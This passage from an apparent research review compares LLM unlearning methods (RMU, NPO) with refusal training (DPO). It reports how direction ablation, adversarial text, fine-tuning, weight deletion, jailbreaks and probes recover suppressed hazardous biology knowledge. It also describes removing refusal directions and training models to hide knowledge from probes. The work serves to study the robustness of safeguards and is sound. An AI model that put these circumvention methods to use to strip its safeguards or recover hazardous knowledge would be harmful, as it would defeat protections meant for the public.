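The paper's additional results show that DPO's middle position depends on details of the tests. With chat formatting, fine-tuning on five hazardous examples recovered 92% of the gap for DPO and 90% for RMU. Optimized text recovered 53% for DPO and 55% for NPO. Both pairs are effectively tied, so DPO is still clearly in the middle only under direction ablation and weight deletion.

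Direction ablation gives even less consistent results when the researcher doesn't have the original model. In that case, Łucki and colleagues compared the protected model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text.

| Source of the comparison activations | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, hazardous questions | 64.9% | 45.7% | 56.1% |
| Protected model, Wikipedia text | 52.5% | 49.4% | 47.8% |
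| Protected model, MMLU questions | 54.6% | 42.2% | 56.1% |

DPO has the lowest score of the three with Wikipedia text and the highest with MMLU questions. Its score with the original model is 5.4 points higher than the 50.7% in the main table, although both appear to come from the same test. Using the higher figure, ablation would have recovered 77% of DPO's gap instead of 62%.

Chance alone makes a score near 50% uncertain by almost three points, or about eight percentage points when expressed as a share of these gaps. There was also only one trained model per method, so nobody knows how much the results would change if the training were repeated. RMU's full recovery under ablation is far too large for these problems to explain. The difference between NPO (47%) and DPO (58%) with optimized text is much less certain.

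### Objections to the design

The comparison may make refusal training look more like unlearning than it usually is. Unlike this DPO model, ordinary chat models that refuse dangerous requests still tend to pick the right letter on multiple-choice questions, as Epifantsev and colleagues found. Their WMDP scores would barely fall, so there would be almost no lost accuracy to recover. On this benchmark, RMU and NPO suppress more than ordinary refusal training, at least until someone tampers with the model.

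The refusal training was also sensitive to formatting. An early DPO model trained only on questions in chat format scored 28.7% in that format and 46.8% without it. Łucki and colleagues then trained on both formats, which made the baseline stronger. A less careful developer would probably have ended up with a weaker safeguard.

Łucki and colleagues gave RMU more individual attention than the other methods. They studied how it behaves and adapted part of their search for optimized text to the layers it changes. This was reasonable, because the standard search had failed against RMU and they wanted to know whether the failure meant anything. But a similar effort on NPO might have recovered more knowledge, so the scores are best read as minimums for what each model still knows.

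Li and colleagues had promised protection against users who can't see the weights, but most of the tests assume users who can. Łucki and colleagues also tried several simple methods on RMU that need only a chat window, such as rephrasing questions or translating them into less common languages. None of them helped much. Even when they supplied the beginning of a correct answer, which requires some control over the model's reply, the rest came out as gibberish. They don't report the same attempts on the DPO model, so the study doesn't show which safeguard would hold up better against ordinary users.

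All the models in the main comparison come from one original model with seven billion weights, and evidence from other models is limited. In another test, Łucki and colleagues made small changes to the WMDP-Bio questions, using the activations of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B to decide where. With suitable changes, this model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. The altered questions also raised the accuracy of an RMU-trained version of the much larger Mixtral-8x7B by up to 29%. RMU's weakness is therefore not specific to Zephyr-7B, but Łucki and colleagues did not compare RMU with refusal training on Mixtral.

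Finally, choosing the right letter is easier than giving a useful explanation. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined what two unlearned Llama-3-8B models wrote when direction ablation had changed their answers. The reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% to 47% of these cases, and many of the other explanations were contradictory or unrelated to the answer. However, even when these models had been right all along, their reasoning was sound only about 60% of the time, so much of the incoherence came from the unlearning itself. The samples were small, but a recovered score of 60% does not necessarily mean that the model can explain 60% of the material.

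### Replications and replies

Later work has described the result differently. Shankar and colleagues report the conclusion that unlearning and safety fine-tuning do not differ meaningfully in robustness, since both mostly obscure knowledge. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether unlearned models can still use a concept in harmless contexts, describes the claim that unlearning beats safety training as contested. It cites the weakness of refusals to adversarial attacks as evidence for the claim and the results of Łucki and colleagues as evidence against it.

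The closest replication is by Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They tested RMU, NPO and DPO on Zephyr-7B, with an original WMDP-Bio score of 64.5%, and used many of the same methods. They trained NPO and DPO with two different retain losses. One compares the model's output probabilities with the original's using KL divergence, and the other uses the mean squared error (MSE) between their logarithms. Their scores give these shares of the gap recovered:

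| Safeguard | Protected score | Direction ablation | Optimized input text | Deleting selected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 99% | 8% | 81% |
| NPO with KL | 28.8% | 94% | 10% | 77% |
| NPO with MSE | 27.0% | 91% | 69% | 77% |
| DPO with KL | 29.1% | 86% | 40% | 70% |
| DPO with MSE | 28.0% | 74% | 15% | 74% |

The main finding still holds, as all five models kept most of the knowledge and direction ablation recovered at least 74% of the gap in each. But NPO lost its advantage. It was almost as easy to undo as RMU, and DPO was now the most robust to direction ablation. These NPO models had also kept more general ability, scoring about 56% on MMLU compared with 52% in the earlier study. This fits the idea that the first NPO model was robust because it was trained unusually forcefully, although the two studies differ in other ways too.

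Optimized text gave very uneven results. It recovered 8% of RMU's gap here, compared with 70% in the original study, and its success against NPO ranged from 10% to 69% depending on the retain loss. Apparently, little can be concluded from a failed search for such text. The replication can't settle the logit lens exception, because Dang and colleagues applied the lens only at the last layer, where it shows little more than the model's normal answer. All the models scored about 28% at that layer.

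They also computed directions from cybersecurity questions and ablated them while the models answered biology questions. This recovered 91% of RMU's gap on WMDP-Bio and between 50% and 89% for the NPO and DPO models. A direction computed from cybersecurity questions can't contain the answers to biology questions, so this is particularly good evidence that the models still had those answers.

When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, however, WMDP scores stayed well below the original model's. Łucki and colleagues had reported full recovery with 1,000 examples of ordinary biology, so the choice of harmless text seems to matter.

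Dang and colleagues found another similarity, which can be observed without access to the weights. They replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget set. Accuracy fell by 19% relative to the original model for RMU, by 28% and 51% for the two NPO models, and by 32% and 58% for the two DPO models. Both unlearning and refusal training had made the model less accurate when a hazardous term appeared, even in a harmless question.

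Other studies also cast doubt on the idea that NPO removes knowledge. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) gives examples in which an NPO model produces the same correct answer as the original model when adversarial text precedes a WMDP-Bio question. A version that also used sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights whose loss stays low under small changes, kept giving different answers from the original. Shankar and colleagues explain that small changes to the model's weights can reverse the unlearning from standard NPO. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) finds NPO on Zephyr-7B highly vulnerable to further training on the forget set, although that text could also teach the model the answers.

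*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, rather than on biology. This raised the RMU model's WMDP-Bio score from 28.1% to 69.5% and the NPO model's from 26.8% to 49.3%, closing 92% and 48% of the gap to the original model's 73.2%. These shares are similar to those Łucki and colleagues got with five hazardous examples. The NPO model wrote incoherent text, though, so its higher score may not reflect usable knowledge.

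The same training recovered only 14% of the gap for a model that had been taught to answer "I don't know", which is a method much closer to refusal training. That model's MMLU score was 47.3% before the test and 41.1% after it, so its low recovery may partly reflect general damage. It was still the most resistant of the six models tested, ahead of all those trained with methods meant to make a model forget.

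## Whether the knowledge can still be read inside the model

Researchers can test for hidden knowledge by using direction ablation or fine-tuning to try to bring a model's answers back. They can also leave the model's behaviour as it is and look for the answers in its activations, which requires access to the model's internals. Finding them shows that the information is there, but not that someone chatting with the model could get it.

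Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested Who's Harry Potter, an early unlearned model. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made it in 2023 by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on text in which generic content replaced the details of the Harry Potter books. By their own measure of how well a model continues text about the books, it had lost 77% of its familiarity with them. Lynch and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations, using trivia questions with two possible answers. The probes found the right answer as often as in the original model on easy questions, and slightly less often on hard ones. But the unlearned model also answered trivia questions nearly as well as the original, so the probes found little knowledge beyond what its answers already showed. Later studies tested models that had stopped giving the answers.

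### Copying activations into a model that knows the answer

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* proposes a score for how much of an unlearned fact remains in a model's activations. The researchers compared three versions of a small Llama model using TOFU's invented authors. The full model was trained on every author, the retain model was trained on every author except those in the forget set, and the unlearned model was the full model after unlearning.

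They first gave the full model a question with its correct answer and recorded the log-probability of the words that carry the fact, such as a name. They then ran the retain model on the same text, replaced the full model's residual stream after layer $\ell$ with the retain model's, and let the full model's later layers finish the computation. This lowered the answer's log-probability by $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell$, which measures how much the full model relies at that layer on information that the retain model lacks. They repeated the replacement with the unlearned model's activations and got a fall of $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell$. If those activations still carry the fact, the full model can use them and the log-probability hardly falls; otherwise, it should fall about as far as it did with the retain model.

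The score averages the ratio of the two falls, giving more weight to layers where the retain model made a bigger difference:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell \cdot \text{clip}\big(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell / \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell,\, 0,\, 1\big)}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell}$$

The sums leave out layers where $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell$ is 0.05 or less, and "clip" keeps each ratio between 0 and 1. Suppose the retain model's activations cause falls of 1 and 3 at two layers, and the unlearned model's cause falls of 0.5 and 0.6. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.2, and the depth is $(0.5 + 0.6)/4 \approx 0.28$. Depth ranges from 0, where the fact is intact, to 1, where it is as absent as in the retain model. As a check, the researchers scored a model that had seen only half of the forget set and got 0.496.

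A threshold of 0.77 best separated 30 models that had trained on the forget set from 30 that hadn't. These are the scores of the best version of each method, which the researchers chose without looking at depth:

| Training | Depth |
|---|---|
| Supervised training to answer "I don't know" | 0.25 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.69 |

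Only two of the eight methods tested passed the threshold, and neither is in the table. Supervised training, the simplest form of refusal training, changed the least inside the model. But DPO went slightly deeper than NPO and RMU, so the score doesn't cleanly separate refusal training from unlearning. The score also depends heavily on the training settings. When the researchers included depth in their criteria for choosing the best NPO model, the learning rate of the chosen model was two and a half times as high, and depth rose by 0.2. This fits the suggestion that Łucki and colleagues' NPO model was robust because they had trained it forcefully.

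Patching can also find facts that the logit lens misses. For the answer "historical fiction" in one DPO model, the logit-lens version of the score was 0.80, which suggests that the fact was mostly gone, but the patching version was 0.21. Training had apparently changed the form of the activations so that the final matrix could no longer decode them, though the full model's middle layers still could.

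A high depth score is harder to interpret because scrambled activations would also disrupt the full model's answer, and the clipping makes damage beyond the retain model's level look like perfect unlearning. RMU's 0.67 may therefore partly reflect scrambling. The test has also covered only TOFU, where facts about invented authors are easy to isolate.

### Decoding written answers from hidden layers

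*Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses probes that generate answers instead of choosing between options. At each layer, the researchers took a copy of the model's final matrix, trained it on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20%. One question, based on a BBC article, was when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, Llama-2-7B answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005.

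Researchers turned the multiple-choice questions in WMDP-Bio into open-ended ones and had a language model grade the answers. Zephyr-7B scored nearly zero after gradient difference or NPO, yet probes recovered substantial hazardous content from its hidden layers. RMU leaked more than NPO on this test, although its multiple-choice score was lower (31.2% compared with 42.5%). Li and colleagues had found little in RMU models with linear probes, so a probe that only picks an answer letter can miss information that a more flexible probe finds.

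A flexible probe can also learn more by itself. With 32,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the probe's matrix has about 131 million parameters. On TOFU, the probe may train on some questions about an author and be tested on others about the same author. The researchers compared their results with the original model's, but a model that had never seen the texts would have been a better control.

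They also proved that a model's output can conceal what its activations contain. Let $W$ be the final matrix and $v$ a direction in the activations. If $Wv$ has the same value for every token, moving along $v$ raises all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. More generally, let $\varepsilon$ be the most by which any entry of $Wv$ differs from a common value. Then, under the theorem's assumptions,

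$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}(\mu_S),$$

where $S$ is the sensitive content, $Z$ the next token, $C$ the text so far and $\mu_S$ the average position along $v$ for that content. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the next token reveals nothing about $S$, however much the activations contain. The theorem shows that such hiding is possible, but not that unlearning produces it.

The researchers then trained a model to defeat the probes, a method they call PARS. Its objective is

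$$\min_\theta \left[\ell_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\ell_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\ell_p\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)\right],$$

where $\ell_p$ is the total loss of probes at a chosen set of layers $L_p$, $\phi^*(\theta)$ stands for the best probes for the current model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The minus sign rewards the model for making even the best probes fail. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is NPO's.

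On news articles, the original model scored 63.7 out of 100 for knowledge of the forget set. PARS lowered this to 40.1 and NPO to 41.3. Further training on a small part of the forget set, which requires access to the weights, raised the scores to 45.3 and 50.1. Scores for reproducing articles word for word rose to 26.8 with PARS and 41.5 with NPO. The paper's introduction reports reductions of 19% and 61% on these two measures compared with another robust method, but the results table gives about 10% and 35%. On TOFU, PARS and NPO scored the same after relearning. The PARS model also still leaked much of the knowledge under ordinary sampling. When the researchers drew 64 answers to each question about the news articles, its leakage score was 80.6, compared with 96.4 for the original model. Training with PARS took two to three times as long as with NPO, and the researchers did not test PARS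 on hazardous biology.

### Restoring features in image classifiers

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to restore forgotten classes in image classifiers rather than language models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as combinations of a few features, to find the features for one class, such as birds. They then pushed those features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original model and ran the remaining layers. If the model recognised birds again, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the class.

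Most of the 12 methods failed this test. One of them, training on random labels, had reduced accuracy on birds to 0%, but restoring the features raised it to 100%. However, a classifier retrained without any bird pictures also went from 0% to 99.6%. Jang and colleagues explain that the retraining started from a pretrained model, which already had robust visual features. A model retrained this way is therefore a poor reference for one that really lacks the knowledge.

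The test also adds the features it is meant to detect, at ten times the difference between the two models. A successful restoration therefore shows that the later layers can still use bird features, but not that the earlier layers still produce them. Activation patching avoids this problem by copying activations out of the unlearned model. A failed restoration is also ambiguous. One method that resets some layers stayed at 0% throughout, either because the information was gone or because the new layers could not use the old features.

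### Refused answers and the recognition of harm

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether probes can predict answers that refusal-trained models decline to give. They asked three chat models for figures such as the average IQ of a country, and got answers with jailbreaks that can be typed into a chat window. Then they gave the models a harmless sentence naming the country and trained a linear probe to predict the jailbroken answer from the activations. On countries the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the jailbroken answers at above 0.8.

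Some probes trained on the base models, which had no refusal training, also worked on the chat versions. This suggests that refusal training left those representations largely in place. The results were weaker for politicians and invented names, and for the two smaller models. A probe might also estimate a country's IQ figure from something harmless, such as its wealth, even if the model hasn't stored the refused answer. The questions were about contentious statistics, and nobody has shown the same for detailed answers about pathogens.

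Other studies examine whether a model still represents a request as harmful when it doesn't refuse it. A chat model reads a request followed by a few fixed formatting tokens that mark where its answer begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether it was harmful, while activations at the end of the formatting tokens grouped by whether the model would refuse. When the model mistakenly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request still grouped with those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the formatting tokens they grouped with those for requests it accepted.

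To show that the two signals do different things, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness signal to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal signal generally did not. The researchers also fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept such requests, but their harmfulness signal barely changed.

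Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, got a similar result by ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while a probe for moral content stayed 100% accurate. That probe had scored 100% at each of 25 stages of the model's training, so its task may be too easy to reveal a partial loss. The model's moral judgements are a better check, and they hardly changed, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.75. Both studies show that a model can stop refusing and still recognise harm. Neither measures hazardous knowledge, since a model can tell that a question is dangerous without knowing the answer.

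### Differences between layers and methods

Refusal training generally leaves answers easier to read inside the model than unlearning does. Łucki and colleagues found this pattern using the logit lens, but the DPO models in the patching study are an exception.

Whether knowledge can still be read inside an unlearned model depends on the layer. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations on the same text before and after unlearning. The activations stayed very similar through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that. RMU can change activations in much earlier layers, as it does in Zephyr-7B.

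Whether the knowledge can still be read also depends on the unlearning method. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used linear probes to measure how much information the original and unlearned models share about whether a text was in the forget set. The maximum is one bit. On a Llama model, they found 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for a retrained model. These probes test whether a model recognises a forgotten text, which it could do without knowing what the text says. A model that blocks answers about a subject has to recognise the subject, so some of these bits may come from the block itself.

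### Knowledge that probes cannot read

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested such methods on small models known in advance to hold or lack certain facts. The models learned the birthplaces of invented people, each from a list of 12 cities, and then unlearned those of 48 people. One comparison model never learned these 48 facts. In others, Kaleem froze the lower layers during unlearning, so the facts had to remain there. To keep the probes from learning the answers, Kaleem scored each person only with probes trained on no prompts about that person. The probes distinguished the models with frozen layers from the one that never learned the facts, but the models' own answers did not.

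On Qwen3-0.6B, probes found the right city for 11% to 17% of the forgotten people after NPO and 10% after RMU. They also found it for 10% in the never-taught model, so by this test both methods had removed the facts. Kaleem then trained each model on half of these unrelated facts and tested it on the other half, much as Deeb and Roger had done. Both unlearned models improved more on the untrained half than the never-taught model did, and the RMU model improved even more than the model that hadn't undergone unlearning. The facts must have survived in a form that the linear probes couldn't read.

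The evidence is stronger for RMU than for NPO. If one picks a forgotten person at random from each model, the unlearned model has an 82% chance of showing the larger gain with RMU, but only about a 60% chance with NPO; 50% would mean no difference. The models were also tiny and had only recently learned these one-word facts.

The output probabilities contained another trace of the knowledge. A model that never learned where someone was born should not give the true city an especially low probability. In the NPO models, the true city's log-probability was 23 to 46 lower than in the never-taught model, and with RMU it was 8 lower. Some of this was general damage, because NPO also lowered the probabilities for people whom no model had learned about, but the drop was clearly larger for the forgotten people. Detecting this trace requires only token probabilities and a never-taught model for comparison.

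## Whether refusal and unlearning use the same internal mechanism

If hazardous knowledge survives in a model's weights but doesn't reach the output, something in the model must be blocking it. Refusal training and unlearning could both block it with the same kind of mechanism, such as a vector that the model adds to its residual stream whenever it detects a hazardous topic. They could also use the very same vector, which would then cause both the refusals and the apparent loss of knowledge. This is a much stronger claim, because it means that anyone who disabled a model's refusals would also recover the unlearned knowledge.

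Direction ablation can help distinguish these possibilities. If removing the direction behind refusals also brings back the missing knowledge, the two safeguards probably depend on the same direction. If the refusals stop but the knowledge stays missing, they probably depend on different directions, even if they work in the same way. Łucki and colleagues ablated directions in protected models, but their results don't settle this because they found those directions by comparing each protected model with the original. That comparison picks up whatever the training changed, whether or not it is related to ordinary refusals.

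### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction in the activations that controls refusals in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at different layers and token positions to get many candidate directions. They kept the one that best controlled refusals while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

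Removing this direction, which requires access to the weights, stopped the models from refusing harmful requests that they had almost always refused before. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

A single direction doesn't fully account for refusal, though. With that direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 80% of a standard set of harmful requests, but with only 23% when its default safety instructions came before the request. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports families of directions that control refusals, spanning up to five dimensions in every model tested.

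In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of criminal requests, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to zero, so the different kinds of refusal overlap but are not identical. On Llama-3-8B, removing the direction for one kind stopped 14% to 39% of refusals in a mixed test, while removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together stopped about 70%.

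### The direction behind RMU

Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai examined RMU in much the same way in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. On hazardous prompts, the activations of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B suddenly became much longer at the layer that RMU targets, and no longer resembled those of the original model. Arditi and Chughtai describe this as flooding the residual stream with "junk". They found one junk direction for biology and one for cybersecurity by subtracting the original model's activations from the RMU model's, which requires access to both models.

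Removing the two directions made the model write coherent text again and recovered about 71% of the gap on WMDP-Bio and 45% on WMDP-Cyber. The model regained its coherence more fully than its knowledge. For example, when asked to name a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common antiviral drug, the original model named one and the RMU model wrote gibberish. With those directions removed, the RMU model replied fluently that no such mutation was known.

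Arditi and Chughtai took the remaining gap as a sign of deeper unlearning. They suggested that RMU had replaced some neurons' useful output with junk, but their preliminary tests of this were inconclusive. The rest of the biology knowledge was probably still in the model, since Łucki and colleagues later closed the whole gap by removing a separate direction at each layer.

One of RMU's developers commented under the post that it was no longer clear whether to call RMU unlearning or a robust form of refusal. Arditi replied that refusal is an implicit classifier in front of an intact capability, while unlearning tries to interfere with the capability itself. By that description, RMU looks a lot like refusal, because it also has to recognise hazardous text before it scrambles the activations, and it leaves the underlying capability largely intact.

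RMU and refusal training therefore seem to use the same kind of mechanism, but RMU's design makes a shared switch unlikely. The target vector is random, and Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, prove that a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any particular meaningful one. If $u$ is a random direction in $d$ dimensions and $r$ is the refusal direction, then

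$$P\big(|\cos(u, r)| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - 2e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the probability is at least 98.8%. The proof assumes that every direction is equally likely, but RMU draws each of the vector's entries from between 0 and 1, so none is negative. This shouldn't matter much unless the refusal direction has mostly positive or mostly negative entries. Huu-Tien and colleagues measured the cosines between random vectors and a refusal direction and found that these were also close to zero.

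That argument applies only to RMU's target vector. Training could still have connected the scrambling to refusals in some other way, and NPO and DPO have no target vector. Experiments are needed to determine whether these methods share an internal mechanism with ordinary refusals.

### A test on six unlearned models

The August 2026 LessWrong study that fine-tuned unlearned models on school mathematics problems also tested whether refusal and unlearning share an internal mechanism. It covered six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had trained to forget hazardous biology. The methods were RMU, NPO, gradient difference, training to answer "I don't know" (IDK-AP), and variants of RMU and NPO with ILU, an addition meant to help unlearning withstand later fine-tuning. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio and refused 98% of requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of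 harmful instructions.

The researcher computed a refusal direction for each version and checked it on harmful requests not used to compute it. Only the ILU-RMU version had a clean refusal direction. Removing it cut the refusal rate from 98% to 0%, but the WMDP-Bio score did not recover. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 1.4 points, less than 4% of the gap to the original model. Removing control directions, some built in the same way and others random, had no effect on the score either.

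A second test removed the direction given by the difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on prompts from the forget set. This raised the ILU-RMU version's score from 34.3% to 57.9%, which is 61% of the gap. MMLU stayed flat, and the control directions produced no significant recovery. In this model, one direction controlled refusals and another controlled much of the missing knowledge. This makes the first result more convincing, because it shows that the knowledge was recoverable even though removing the refusal direction had not recovered it.

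The other five versions did not allow such a clear comparison:

| Version | Removing the refusal direction | Gap recovered by removing the forget-set direction | Gap recovered by fine-tuning on mathematics | MMLU before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Only partly reduced refusals | 57% | 92% | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | Stopped refusals, no recovery | 61% | 61% | 65.3%, 59.4% |
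| NPO | Text too incoherent to test | 64% | 48% | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | Text too incoherent to test | None confirmed | 37% | 54.7%, 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | Text too incoherent to interpret | None confirmed | 59% | 24.9%, 54.7% |
| IDK-AP | No refusals left to remove | 19% | 14% | 47.3%, 41.1% |

The fine-tuning results agree with the ablation results for RMU, ILU-RMU and NPO, although the NPO model's incoherent text makes both of its gains hard to interpret. The gradient difference result is harder to interpret because that model's MMLU score began at chance and more than doubled. Its WMDP-Bio score probably rose because the fine-tuning repaired general damage.

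When ablating the forget-set direction changed an answer, the model gave sound reasoning for the new one in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In another 23% and 10%, respectively, it chose the correct letter but its explanation didn't support the choice. In the remaining 37% and 43%, the explanation was contradictory or incoherent, compared with about 7% for the original Llama model. These percentages are consistent with samples of about 30 answers, which would give each a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points.

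### A model that lost its ordinary refusals

The IDK-AP version refused none of the AdvBench requests, although its training taught it to decline questions. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearners Can Lie* that this method does make a model say "I don't know" to many biology questions. So it seems possible to teach a model one kind of refusal while destroying another.

The loss of refusals after IDK-AP training would make sense if professing ignorance and declining to help with harm rely on partly different directions. Joad and colleagues found some support for this, since the directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for requests that were vague or beyond the model's abilities. A simpler explanation is that IDK-AP also trains the model to keep answering other questions, and fine-tuning on benign data can weaken refusals by itself. The loss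 of refusals shows that the training had side effects, but not which mechanism produces the "I don't know" answers.

Other unlearning methods can damage refusals too. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) reports that, in tests mostly on models with 1.5 billion weights, unlearning by gradient ascent destroyed the refusals that safety training had installed. NPO did less damage, and RMU did almost none. However, RMU also failed to make the model forget much, so its result is weak evidence of how successful unlearning would affect refusals.

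### Unlearning with a refusal vector

Huu-Tien and colleagues asked what would happen if the target vector in RMU-style unlearning had a meaning. One of their methods adds a chosen direction $v$, of length one, to the activations on forget-set text. If $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's activation, training moves the new model's activation towards

$$h_{\text{ref}} + c\,v,$$

where $c$ sets the strength. Another method does the opposite and moves the activation towards

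$$h_{\text{ref}} - c\,(h_{\text{ref}} \cdot v)\,v,$$

which removes the part that lies along $v$ when $c = 1$. The experiments used much larger values of $c$, so the training pushed that part far past zero. Both methods also use RMU's retain loss.

The refusal vector came from a linear probe trained to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Responses counted as refusals if they contained phrases such as "I'm sorry". The WMDP scores in this table cover both biology and cybersecurity.

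| Model | Training | Requests | Refusals before | Refusals after | WMDP before | WMDP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Add random vector | Harmless | 8.6% | 9.6% | 54.4% | 26.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | Add refusal vector | Harmless | 8.6% | 37.5% | 54.4% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Add random vector | Harmless | 3.8% | 4.8% | 58.7% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Add refusal vector | Harmless | 3.8% | 100.0% | 58.7% | 31.8% |
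| Zephyr-7B | Suppress refusal vector | Harmful | 90.3% | 49.0% | 54.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Suppress refusal vector | Harmful | 98.1% | 1.9% | 58.7% | 38.4% |

Random and refusal vectors lowered the WMDP score by similar amounts, but only the refusal vector made the models refuse more. Suppressing the refusal vector also lowered the score, this time while making the models refuse less. Unlearning can therefore come with more refusals, fewer or about the same number, depending on which vector the developer chooses. (Llama-3's MMLU score fell by almost nine points when training suppressed the refusal vector, so general damage may account for part of the lower WMDP score in that case.)

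The version of Llama-3 that refused every harmless request still scored 62.5% on MMLU, only 1.3 points below the original, because the scoring method ignores refusals. The refusals probably spread far beyond the hazardous topics because some of the refusal vector leaked into ordinary conversations, where even a weak signal could trigger an apology. A similar leak of a random vector might have had no visible effect.

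Using a meaningful vector instead of a random one didn't make the unlearning harder to reverse. Huu-Tien and colleagues tested four Zephyr models that they had trained with random, refusal, truthfulness and sentiment vectors. They used the original model to find the direction that unlearning had added to each one, then removed it. WMDP-Bio scores returned to between 62.5% and 63.8%, compared with 63.9% before unlearning. They acknowledge that their methods may only mask knowledge.

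Adding a vector while the model runs is not enough for unlearning, however. When Huu-Tien and colleagues did this with a truthfulness vector, the WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. Training apparently has to teach the model when to apply the vector as well as which vector to use. Two safeguards could therefore overlap in another way, if they recognise hazardous text by the same internal signal but respond to it with different vectors. Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal makes this plausible.

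Other developers have also built refusals into unlearning. Gu and colleagues' method, ReVa, takes a model that has already undergone RMU and trains its activations on forget-set text towards a vector associated with saying "I don't know". The share of hazardous biology questions that the model declined rose from 1.4% to 60.9%. When the researchers asked each question again, the model refused 45.4% of the questions both times. Because ReVa adds refusals after RMU has suppressed the knowledge, the resulting model may have two separate mechanisms, one that suppresses the knowledge and one that produces refusals. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports good unlearning whether a method redirects a concept towards random noise or towards a vector that produces refusals.

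Yoon and colleagues describe another method, LUNAR, as redirecting activations towards regions that express an inability to answer. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* found that the difference between activations on refused and answered questions almost exactly matched the direction of LUNAR's edit, with a cosine of 0.988. But the refused questions were the ones the model had been made to forget, so this result doesn't connect LUNAR to ordinary safety refusals.

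### What would settle the question

The August study gives good evidence that refusals and unlearning use separate mechanisms in one model. The refusal direction worked almost perfectly, the controls behaved as expected, and the upper limit on recovery was tight. But the study was a short project done as part of a training programme, and its only clean case was a variant of RMU. RMU's random target made a shared mechanism unlikely, so the result was expected from the method's design. The NPO models were too incoherent for the test, so the study provides much less evidence about NPO, whose loss comes from DPO and which might be more likely to share a mechanism with refusal training.

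The refusal direction may also have been too narrow. The researcher checked it on general harmful requests, while the missing knowledge was about biology. If a separate refusal component suppressed answers about biology, removing the general direction could have left that component in place. A stronger test would be to remove all the directions that control refusals, including any specific to biology or to claiming not to know, and confirm that each kind of refusal had stopped.

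The test would also need a model in which refusal and unlearning are expected to share a mechanism. Huu-Tien and colleagues' models that unlearned with a refusal vector would be ideal, because their developers used the same vector for refusal and unlearning. If removing the ordinary refusal direction restored knowledge in those models but not in standard RMU or NPO models, the failure in the standard models could not be explained by a faulty test. The comparison should also include a model narrowly trained to refuse, such as Łucki and colleagues' DPO model, because its refusal training lowered its multiple-choice scores, as unlearning does.

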